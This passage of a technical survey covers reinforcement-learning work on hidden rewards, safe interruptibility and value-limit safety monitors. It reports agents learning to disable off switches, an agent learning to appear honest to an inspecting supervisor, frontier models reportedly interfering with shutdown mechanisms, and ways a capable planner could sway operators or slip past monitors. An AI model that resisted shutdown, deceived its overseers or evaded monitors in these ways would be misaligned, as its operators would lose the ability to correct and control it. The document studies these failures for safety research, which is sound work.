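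The researchers tested Monitored MBIE-EB in a grid called Bottleneck, in which some cells have a permanently hidden reward of −10. Pressing a button revealed the other rewards every time in one version and 5 percent of the time in another. Monitored MBIE-EB found the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, though it took much longer in the second. The 2024 algorithm kept entering the cells with hidden rewards. It had started with random guesses about those rewards, between −0.1 and 0.1, and couldn't correct them because the rewards stayed hidden. Starting it with pessimistic guesses would eventually solve this. In 48 other test problems, taken from the 2024 paper, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the 2024 algorithm in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

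The Bottleneck test favours pessimism because the hidden rewards were as bad as the agent assumed, so it lost nothing by avoiding them. A fairer test would also put some high rewards in the hidden cells.

In the 5 percent version, the agent needed 30 percent fewer steps on average when the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked, including when rewards become visible and what the agent has to do to see them. Someone designing a system to conceal rewards might want to withhold this information.

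### Guessing the hidden rewards

A table of average rewards gives no estimate for states in which the agent has never seen a reward. A neural network can estimate these rewards by generalising from similar states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. A table would need entries for more than 10¹⁸ states, so the robot uses one network to predict rewards and another to estimate Q-values.

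In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, which reduced that reward by 0.2. The robot with a reward network soon learned to water the plants without asking. A robot that treated an unseen reward (⊥) as 0 kept asking at every step. Treating ⊥ as 0 explains why it asked when watering a dry plant, because the watering earned 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it asked and appeared to earn nothing if it didn't. That doesn't explain why the robot also asked when it was only moving around. A third robot, which learned only from the rewards it saw, asked only when it watered.

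In the second experiment, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room. The reward network learned from that half, and the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. In theory the robot can't solve this problem, because nothing it sees rules out the possibility that the plants on the right should stay dry. The network succeeded because the plants on both sides looked alike and had the same needs.

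The researchers then put four cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus carried a hidden penalty of −1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different in its observations. It can't correct this error because it never sees the penalty. Mohammedalamen and Bowling formally define the error, which they call overgeneralisation, in a version of the paper published in 2026. A minimax agent would have avoided the cacti, but only by watering nothing in the right half.

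Mohammedalamen and Bowling look for a compromise by training 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to predict similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for new ones. To train a cautious policy, they repeatedly draw ten of the networks and improve the policy according to the average of the five that predict the least reward for it. A stricter version uses only the network that predicts the least.

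For this test, the left half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also contained plants of unfamiliar kinds. The results for one of these kinds were striking:

| Policy | Waterings per episode, ordinary plants on the left | Waterings per episode, one unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward network | 3.28 | 4.01 |
| Worst five of ten | 4.26 | 0.80 |
| Worst one of ten | 4.23 | 0.76 |

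The robot with a single network watered this unfamiliar kind more than the plants it knew. The researchers suggest that the kind looked like a "super-plant" because its code in the observations was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The figure of 4.01 is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Both cautious policies cut these waterings by about four fifths and watered the ordinary plants more often, so caution had no visible downside here. However, this test was easier than the one the robot failed, because it had already seen that watering a cactus brings a penalty. In the earlier test, it had never seen any plant that shouldn't be watered.

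### Hiding only the size of the reward

Some of the best-known reinforcement learning agents learned without seeing how large their rewards were. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play many Atari video games using the same settings for each. Because points vary widely between games, they clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but DQN received a reward of 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

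Most non-zero rewards in these games lie outside that range, so DQN learned to score often rather than to score highly. The clipping was meant to keep learning stable, whereas the cap on the warehouse robot's total was meant to make tampering less attractive. None of these studies tested whether clipping made an agent safer.

Large rewards cause trouble because they lead to large updates. van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that when the targets double in size, the updates to the lower layers of a network quadruple. Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps a running average μ and a running scale σ of the targets, and trains the network on

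normalised target = (target − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that the actual value estimates stay the same. For example, suppose the network's estimate is 30, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a few large rewards move μ to 50 and σ to 100, the normalised estimate becomes (30 − 50) / 100 = −0.2. Converting it back gives 100 × (−0.2) + 50 = 30, as before.

This suggests a way to hide the size of the reward without destroying that information as clipping does, because Pop-Art stores it in μ and σ. Normalising keeps the values in the same order, which is all the agent needs to choose an action. A designer could therefore give only the learning rule access to μ and σ without changing what the agent learns.

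Removing the clipping changed how agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued a ghost no more than a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the Pop-Art agent went for the valuable mothership and quickly moved on to the next level, but the clipped agent earned more points in the long run by shooting at whatever moved. Hiding the size of the reward can therefore change an agent's strategy without lowering its score. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Pop-Art could replace clipping without reducing overall performance.

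Later agents have used both methods. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on 57 Atari games and compared their median scores with human performance:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Full rewards |
|---|---|---|
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Without Pop-Art | barely 60% | close to 0% |

The agent without Pop-Art performed very badly when it saw the full reward. The agent with Pop-Art did well with full or clipped rewards, and slightly better with clipped ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent trained on clipped rewards is optimising a different objective from the one used to evaluate it. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that clipping was still common in Atari research, and explains that it suits these games because collecting many rewards of any size usually leads to a good score. In a task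 where one rare event matters more than a thousand common ones, clipping would hide that event's greater importance from the agent.

The size of the reward affects learning in simple agents. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a policy-gradient agent with a critic on Catch, a small game, and varied only the scale of the rewards. At the normal scale, the agent scored 0.993 without Pop-Art and 0.975 with it. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, it scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions played about as badly as an agent choosing at random.

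## Experiments that hide interruption from the learning process

The warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because shutdowns in the rain lowered its value estimate for going outside. Several methods let people stop the agent while keeping the lost reward out of its value estimates.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor or by a longer route. The corridor is worth 10 if nobody stops the robot, and the longer route is worth 7. On half of the trips through the corridor, a worker presses a button that halts the robot for the rest of the run, making the run worth 0. A learner that counts these stops values the corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it takes the longer route. It would also give up as much as 3 in reward to disable the button, since that would raise the value of its best route from 7 to 10. A learner that ignores the stops still values the corridor at 10, so it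 keeps using the corridor and has no incentive to disable the button.

Ignoring the stops reduces the robot's capability. It collects 5 per run on average, while the learner that counts the stops collects 7.

### Interruption as a forced action

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than part of its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy that its designers chose, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The agent's data then look as though it had chosen these actions itself.

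Whether this hides the lost reward depends on the learning rule. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning updates the robot's value for entering the corridor towards 10, the value of going on, because that is the best action in the corridor. It does this even if the robot then halts. Sarsa updates towards the value of the action the robot takes next. That value is 10 in half the runs and 0 in the rest, so the value of entering settles at 5.

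Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a variant called Safe-Sarsa. After an interruption, it ignores the forced action and updates as if the agent had followed its own policy.

Their definition of safe interruptibility describes what the agent should eventually learn. Let h be the agent's history up to time t, including any interruptions. Let V*(h) be the most reward an agent could expect from then on if nobody interrupted it again, and let V(h) be what this agent's own policy would earn under the same conditions. The agent is safely interruptible if

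V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as t grows

for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, provided that the designers phase in obedience to the button on a suitable schedule. A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish. Q-learning meets the stronger version. Sarsa fails even the weaker one. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the best policy is worth 2, but it passes through a state where interruptions are common. Sarsa settles on a policy worth 1.8 that avoids this state, and the gap of 0.2 never closes.

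Without the schedule, an agent that people interrupt constantly may never try some of its actions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some button presses. In one version, after n visits to a state, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n and obeys the button with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of a random action that nobody overrides is then at least cc′/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often.

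With c′ = 1, the agent obeys 90 percent of presses after 100 visits to a state and 99 percent after 10,000. This is poor protection for someone standing in front of the robot, especially early in training, when the robot is most likely to need stopping. But these schedules are designed to work even if an operator tries to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the schedules to several agents and expect that practical systems could use faster ones.

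The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes termination. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible, and how to handle scheduled interruptions. A robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. every night should put down what it is carrying first, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to.

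### Discarding interrupted steps

Deleting the interrupted steps from the agent's data would be simpler, but it can distort what the agent learns. Suppose a road is icy one day in ten, and a human takes over the car whenever it reaches ice. If the designers delete those steps, the remaining data contain no ice, and the car learns that the road is safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion does not distort learning if the decision to interrupt depends on the current state and action but not on what follows.

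They use deletion to solve a problem that arises when several agents learn at once. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but it learns to tailgate because of the interruptions to Adam's. Adam's car still obeys him, but he can no longer brake when he needs to, for instance on snow.

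El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learners avoid this problem if each one observes what all the others do and learns values for their combined actions. The problem remains for Q-learners that consider only their own actions, because interrupting one agent changes the rewards another receives for the same action. The remedy is to send a signal to every agent's learning process when any agent has been interrupted, so that it can skip those steps. The signal must be reliable to keep interruptions out of the value estimates.

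### Moving the interrupted agent into a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) hide the interruption by letting the agent continue its task in a simulated world. They reject the simpler option of hiding the button from the agent's sensors, because a robot that happens to lock the operator out will still get longer runs and more reward.

In their method, pressing the button connects the agent's sensors and motor commands to a virtual copy of its surroundings. The agent continues its task there and keeps receiving reward, while the operator steers the physical robot away from danger.

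Returning the agent to the real world is harder, because the robot may be far from its work, and the agent would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore copy the agent. One copy drives the robot back without learning, while the other keeps learning in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the simulation ends and the learning copy takes over.

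They tested this with a Q-learner in a small grid world. The agent received a reward of 10 for each step in a goal cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around the grid and sometimes pressed the button, which moved the agent away from the goal. The agent could disable the button by going to its cell. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Total reward the agent received | Disabled the button? |
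|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary button during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with the two-copy return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent had a strong incentive to disable the ordinary button. Each step spent away from the goal lowered its total reward by 11. The detour to the button added only two steps, while the interruptions after training kept the agent from the goal for nearly 400 steps.

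The simulation removed this incentive, but the agent's reward no longer measured its work. The robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, and the agent received 10 for each. If it had received −1 for each instead, its total reward would have been about 7,070.

The immediate return let some of the lost reward reach the agent, but not enough to make it disable the button in the original layout. Riedl and Harrison also tested a layout with the button moved by one cell and the reward outside the goal changed from −1 to 0. There, the agent with the immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with the two-copy return did not.

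The method can fail if the agent can tell the two worlds apart by how much reward it gets in each. In the corridor example, suppose pressing the button moves the robot into a simulation where carrying on is worth 8 instead of 10. Each stop then lowers the robot's reward by 2, which gives it a reason to prevent stops. If carrying on in the simulation is worth 12, each stop raises its reward by 2, and it has a reason to get itself stopped. Riedl and Harrison predict both effects, and say their method offers no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and change the code connecting it to its sensors.

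Their test was also easy, because a grid world is trivial to copy exactly, the task had only one source of reward, and the agent already knew the way back to it. They have not proved that their method always prevents a Q-learner from learning to disable the button.

### The off-switch test in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested agents that use neural networks. In its off-switch environment, the agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the run ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 on every step, including the steps after an interruption. A run lasts at most 100 steps.

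Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. The direct route then earns 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29. The detour always earns 38, so an agent that ignores the interruption earns 67 less on average. Leike and colleagues measure safety with a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the runs without an interruption. The direct route scores higher on this measure, with 42 compared to 38 for the detour.

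After a million training steps each, A2C (a policy-gradient agent with a critic) had learned to press the button, but Rainbow (an extension of DQN) had not.

Rainbow's result depended on how the researchers recorded its actions. When the interruption cell overrode a move to the left with a move up into the wall, Rainbow had to learn from the move up, which required a small change to its code. If it had learned from the move it proposed, it would have found that moving left often got it stuck, and the interruption would have looked like part of the environment.

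Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their safety score only approximates safe interruptibility. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

### Which learning rules ignore modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning rules does not determine whether an agent ignores interruptions, although Leike and colleagues' results seemed to fit that distinction. Off-policy rules such as Q-learning can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one, whereas on-policy rules such as Sarsa learn about the policy the agent is following.

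They extend the Markov decision process with a function that determines which action is carried out, given the agent's policy and the current state. This modified-action Markov decision process covers interruptions, but also safety filters, damaged motors, and supervisors who inspect the policy before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms:

- **Q-learning** updates towards the best next action.
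- **Virtual Sarsa** updates towards a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does.
- **Empirical Sarsa** updates towards the next action actually carried out.
- **Evolution strategies** try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most total reward.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" proves that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, so on-policy algorithms can ignore modifications too. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future modifications but ignores any modification of the current action. Evolution strategies account for all modifications, because every modification affects the total reward.

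Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in the off-switch environment and in two others. In one, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. In the other, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can do each honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, and cheating earns 1 more in each. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first checks how its policy would behave in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

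| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Simulated or real task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would cheat in both, and is caught (−3) |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same (−3) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and cheats (1) |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real task and cheats, but would be honest in the simulation (3) |

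The policies in the last column were the same in all 100 training runs. The off-switch results were less stable. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to look honest to the supervisor. Value limits, which also depend on inspecting the agent, could fail in a similar way if an algorithm that selects policies by total reward favours agents whose value estimates stay low while they tamper. Q-learning earned the least reward because it never learned to avoid being caught. Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable, since its failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

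### What an agent loses by ignoring interruptions

The whisky results show that a learning rule that ignores an operator's override also ignores the agent's own loss of control, so the agent can't learn to avoid damaging itself. Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can get around this in simple cases by recording the moves the agent intended whenever it is drunk. The randomness then looks like part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid whisky. The designers can still record the moves actually carried out when an operator intervenes, but they have to decide in advance which causes the agent should learn about.

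Hiding an interruption can also be dangerous after training. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that relies on memory because it can't see all the surrounding traffic. When a pilot or safety system takes over, the drone's memory keeps updating along a flight path that its policy did not choose. After the policy regains control, the memory is less informative and the drone is more likely to collide.

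Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that give the drone's network information about interruptions. The best one cut collisions after interruptions by 74 percent and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69 percent, without making uninterrupted flights worse. They studied whether the drone flies safely after an override, which is separate from whether it learns to avoid overrides. A designer may therefore need to hide interruptions from the value estimates while showing them to the policy.

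### Effective disbelief

The methods so far change how the agent learns. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a more general approach that changes what the agent maximises. An agent with "effective disbelief" in an event behaves as if the event could never happen, even if it knows the event is likely.

To achieve this, the designers replace the agent's reward with a constant c whenever the event happens:

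new reward = R if the event does not happen, c if it does

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* proves that an agent maximising this new reward behaves as if it were maximising R and believed the event was impossible. This holds only if the event is unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions can't change its probability. The constant then adds the same amount to every plan, so it can't affect which plan is best.

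Suppose the worker in the corridor tosses a coin each morning and stops the robot only if it lands heads. The designers choose heads as the event and set c to 0. The corridor is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the longer route is worth 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The robot therefore prefers the corridor, just as it would if nobody ever stopped it. Any other value of c would add the same amount to both routes.

If the designers choose "the robot is stopped" as the event, the theorem no longer applies, because the robot can avoid being stopped by taking the longer route. That route is now worth 7, and the corridor is worth 5 + 0.5c. With c = 0, the corridor is worth only 5, so the robot avoids it. With c = 20, the corridor is worth 15 and the robot gains by being stopped. The robot is indifferent to being stopped only when c = 10, which is what it would have earned by going on.

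Crossing a value limit is a riggable event because it depends on what the agent does. For a simple Q-learner, designers could instead record the stop as a forced action. If the warehouse robot pressed the box counter until it crossed the limit of 6, the stop would leave its estimate just above 6. The robot would cross the limit again as soon as it restarted and do no work until someone fixed the counter. Hiding the stop gives the robot no reason to evade the monitor, but it also prevents the robot from learning to leave the counter alone.

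For riggable events, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed policy, which is also the idea behind Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual agent. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people wearing them. It learns to give everyone a wristband to serve more drinks. The designers can instead base the drinks reward on whether a guest would have received a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. But like the counterfactual agent, this robot may ignore real corrections.

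Indifference to interruption also doesn't make an agent cooperate with it. An agent that believes it will never be interrupted would bet on that at any odds, and it has no reason to prepare for an interruption or repair a broken button. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later work will produce agents that help people correct them.

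### Agents that model their operators

Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to a planner that works through a list of possible worlds, adopts the first that fits its experience, and follows the best plan for that world, with occasional periods of random exploration. They prove that even this ideal agent, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in the weaker sense. Its model predicts what follows from each action, and the override changes the action after the agent has planned it, so the agent plans as if its actions will always go through. The proof covers only deterministic worlds.

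A planner that models its own body and its operators would not have this blind spot. It might see a worker stop another robot, or read about the button in a manual, and work out that the corridor is worth 5. It would still know this even if its own interruptions were kept out of its training data. The virtual-world method has a similar weakness. If the planner's goal is to move real boxes and it knows what the button does, a simulated reward gives it no reason to accept being stopped.

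Effective disbelief is more promising here because it doesn't require the agent to be ignorant. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that indifference would persist even if the agent were far more capable than the people controlling it. But their proofs assume that the agent's world model is correct and that the designers can define the event within it. The event must also be unriggable, which is unlikely if operators watch the agent to decide whether to press the button, because a capable planner could influence that decision by behaving well in front of them.

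The experiments by Riedl and Harrison, Leike and colleagues, and Langlois and Everitt did not include a planner of this kind, but theory gives some reason for concern. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, summarises theorems by Thornley showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rational choice often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when this requires a sacrifice.

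Some evidence also comes from language models, which can learn about a shutdown mechanism without having been interrupted. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models with tool access interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. It defines interruptibility to include the agent's inability to tamper with these mechanisms. This protects the mechanisms regardless of the agent's incentives, but an agent with an incentive to avoid being stopped could still try to persuade or deceive their operator.

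## Experiments that stop the agent or call a human when a value crosses a limit

Keeping stops out of the agent's learning changes how it behaves around an off switch, but someone or something still has to decide when to use the switch. With a value limit, a monitor makes that decision. Most experiments with such monitors use an estimate of danger or failure rather than the agent's forecast of its own reward, so they test the mechanism more than the original idea of acting on that forecast.

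### The largest value that can be correct

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no policy can be worth more than

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

and none can be worth less than 0. An estimate of 14 must be wrong, whatever the task is. It corresponds to an average reward of 1.4 per step, which a correctly working reward process can't pay.

With a Q-table, few things can push a value over the limit. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for any entry is at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so entries that start at or below 10 stay there. A value of 14 therefore means either that the agent received a reward above 1, because someone miscoded the reward or something changed the channel that delivers it, or that something altered the table.

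A neural network's estimate can also reach 14 through divergence, in which estimates grow even though the rewards are normal. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain this with a small example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. Two states share a single weight w. The first state's estimated value is w, and the second's is 2w. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w starts at 1 and the learner updates only the first state, with a learning rate of 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.4. This also raises the second state's estimate to 2.8, which raises the next target. After five updates the second state's estimate is 10.8, above the bound.

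Value estimates can diverge when a learner combines the three elements of the "deadly triad": estimates that share weights, targets built from other estimates, and off-policy learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies the targets as the root cause, because a learner that builds them from its own estimates can keep pushing those estimates upward. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that on-policy learning can diverge too.

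To find out how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100. With ordinary Q-learning, estimates left that range in 61 percent of runs. They often exceeded a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later, and none grew without limit.

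A monitor that halted training when a value estimate reached 100 would therefore have stopped most of the ordinary Q-learning runs, including many that would have recovered. The estimate would have been wrong each time, but nobody had tampered with the reward in these experiments, so an overseer looking for tampering would have found none.

The bound also misses tampering that keeps the reward at 1, because such a reward is worth exactly 10 and does not exceed the bound. It would therefore miss the warehouse robot that presses its box counter at every step. The limit of 6 used earlier does catch this robot, but only because the designers know that real deliveries are never worth more than 5.26. In most tasks they would not know the maximum, since finding the best policy is the reason for training the agent. Even the limit of 6 would fail if the counter needed one step to reset after each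 press, because pressing it would then give a reward of 1 on every second step, just as deliveries do. Both would be worth 5.26, so no limit on the total could separate them.

### Overestimation and underestimation

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose five actions are each truly worth 5, and each estimate is independently 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is 6.5 in 31 cases out of 32, so the highest estimate would nearly always cross a limit of 6 even though nothing was wrong. Q-learning then uses this inflated value to update its estimates for earlier states.

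Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the first set overestimates an action's value, the second is not especially likely to overestimate it too. In the Atari experiments, a version that made only this correction crossed the bound in 33 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent without it. Versions that took their targets from a separate, occasionally updated copy of the network were the most stable. Larger networks crossed the bound more often, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected.

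Underestimation delays the alarm from an upper limit, which is why the warehouse robot trips its limit only on the ninth press. With a lower limit, such as a minimum chance of returning to safety, overestimation hides danger instead, and underestimation causes needless stops. A learning rule that gives lower estimates therefore makes a monitor more cautious only if the monitor applies a lower limit.

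### Aborting before the agent reaches a point of no return

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) use a lower limit in *Leave no Trace*. Robots in training often get into states they can't leave, and a person then has to put everything back by hand, which the researchers call a hard reset. To reduce hard resets, they train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state, each with its own reward and Q-function.

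Before the system carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a minimum, Q_min, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes control. When the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this Q-value is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. Because the check happens before the action, it can prevent a mistake that the system could detect only afterwards if it used a limit on received reward. A person steps in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

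In a small grid world with cells the agent couldn't leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The researchers then tested the method on five simulated robot tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, are fully reversible. In the other three, an arm can push a puck out of its reach, and two running robots, a "cheetah" and a "walker", can fall off a cliff.

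On the puck task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. On the cheetah task, it used about a tenth as many hard resets and finished with a substantially higher reward. The agent under standard training had wasted much of its exploration at the bottom of the cliff, waiting for a reset.

In these tasks the reset values could range from 0 to 100, and Q_min was normally 10. Raising it to 80 on the puck task cut hard resets by 33 percent and left the reward almost unchanged. Allowing more reset attempts prevented more hard resets but also lowered the reward. With one attempt, the puck task needed 64 percent fewer hard resets than under standard training. Four attempts cut the remaining hard resets by a factor of 2.5, to about 14 percent of the number under standard training, and the reward fell by less than 25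 percent.

The quality of the estimates also mattered. Eysenbach and colleagues normally trained 20 Q-functions from different starting points and had the agent abort if any of their estimates fell below the limit, Q_min. With only one Q-function, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. In the grid world, when Q_min was high, aborting based on the lowest or average estimate stopped the agent from exploring. It explored efficiently only when all the estimates had to be below the limit before it aborted. On the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

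Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. This is tolerable when the mistake is losing a puck, but the method can't be the only protection against a mistake that must never happen. They also treat every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than losing a puck.

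### Comparing an action with the safe alternative

A fixed limit on a safety estimate can increase the danger when every option is risky. Suppose a robot is sliding towards an edge. Its proposed action has an 85 percent chance of ending in a fall, and the backup policy, which brakes, has a 90 percent chance. A monitor that intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 10 percent would switch to the backup policy, even though braking is more likely to end in a fall.

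Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this by comparing the two risks. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes if

risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup policy > η

where η is a small threshold. The risk is a Q-value learned or calculated from costs instead of rewards, and it estimates the discounted probability of entering an unsafe state. In the sliding example the difference is −5 percentage points, so the agent keeps control. If the proposed action had a 12 percent risk and the backup 2 percent, the difference would be 10 points and a threshold of 1 point would trigger the backup.

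SAILR includes the intervention in the agent's training data. When the backup policy steers the robot to safety, the data record the run as ending there with a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns to avoid actions that trigger the monitor. This incentive made value limits a problem in theory, but it is useful here, provided that the agent can avoid triggering the monitor only by acting more safely.

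The method comes with two guarantees. Let P be the discounted probability that some comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger an intervention. Let ε be how far the trained agent falls short of the best result on its modified task, and σ an allowance for errors in the risk estimate. With small η and σ, and after designers remove the monitor:

loss of reward ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

risk of entering an unsafe state ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (η + σ) / (1 − γ) + ε

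With a discount factor of 0.9, P at 1 percent and ε at zero, the agent loses at most 0.2 on a scale that runs to 10. If the backup has a 2 percent risk, the threshold η is 0.01 and σ is zero, the agent's risk is at most 12 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same threshold gives a limit of 102 percent, which guarantees nothing, so the threshold has to be very close to zero for long tasks.

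The guarantee also requires that, in every state where the monitor might intervene, the agent has some action that would not trigger it. Otherwise the agent may do better by collecting reward first and accepting the penalty later. Under the same condition, Wagener and colleagues extend the guarantee to backups outside the agent's own set of actions, such as an external kill switch.

The SAILR experiments used two simulated robots. One earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The other, a half-cheetah, earned reward for running while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. On both tasks, SAILR led to orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than methods that treat safety as a constraint on the learning problem. On the half-cheetah, its reward after training was comparable to that of constrained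 policy optimization, one of these methods.

One version on the half-cheetah used a simple rule based on the predicted height of the body part after the next action. The agent broke no limits during training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the monitor. They think the rule probably left the agent without an acceptable action in some states. Its clean record under supervision was therefore no evidence that it had learned to be safe. Agents trained with versions that looked several steps ahead stayed safe without the monitor.

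### What the agent does after an intervention

How much a monitor reduces an agent's capability depends partly on what replaces the blocked action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) study this in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, using Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of its surroundings and practises in it. Their shield uses a separate safety model, which covers every possible outcome, to check whether the agent's policy could lead to an unsafe state within the next N steps. It does not use a value limit.

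If the policy fails the check, the shield copies the Q-values for nearby states and trains on the copy, replacing unsafe actions with safe ones. It then picks an action from the updated copy, usually the best one, checks it again, and carries it out. The original Q-table doesn't change, so a temporary obstacle doesn't affect the agent's long-term estimates.

The agent never breaks a safety rule if it starts in a safe state, the safety model is correct, and designers have supplied a fallback that is always safe. This guarantee is stronger than SAILR's but requires much more knowledge of the environment.

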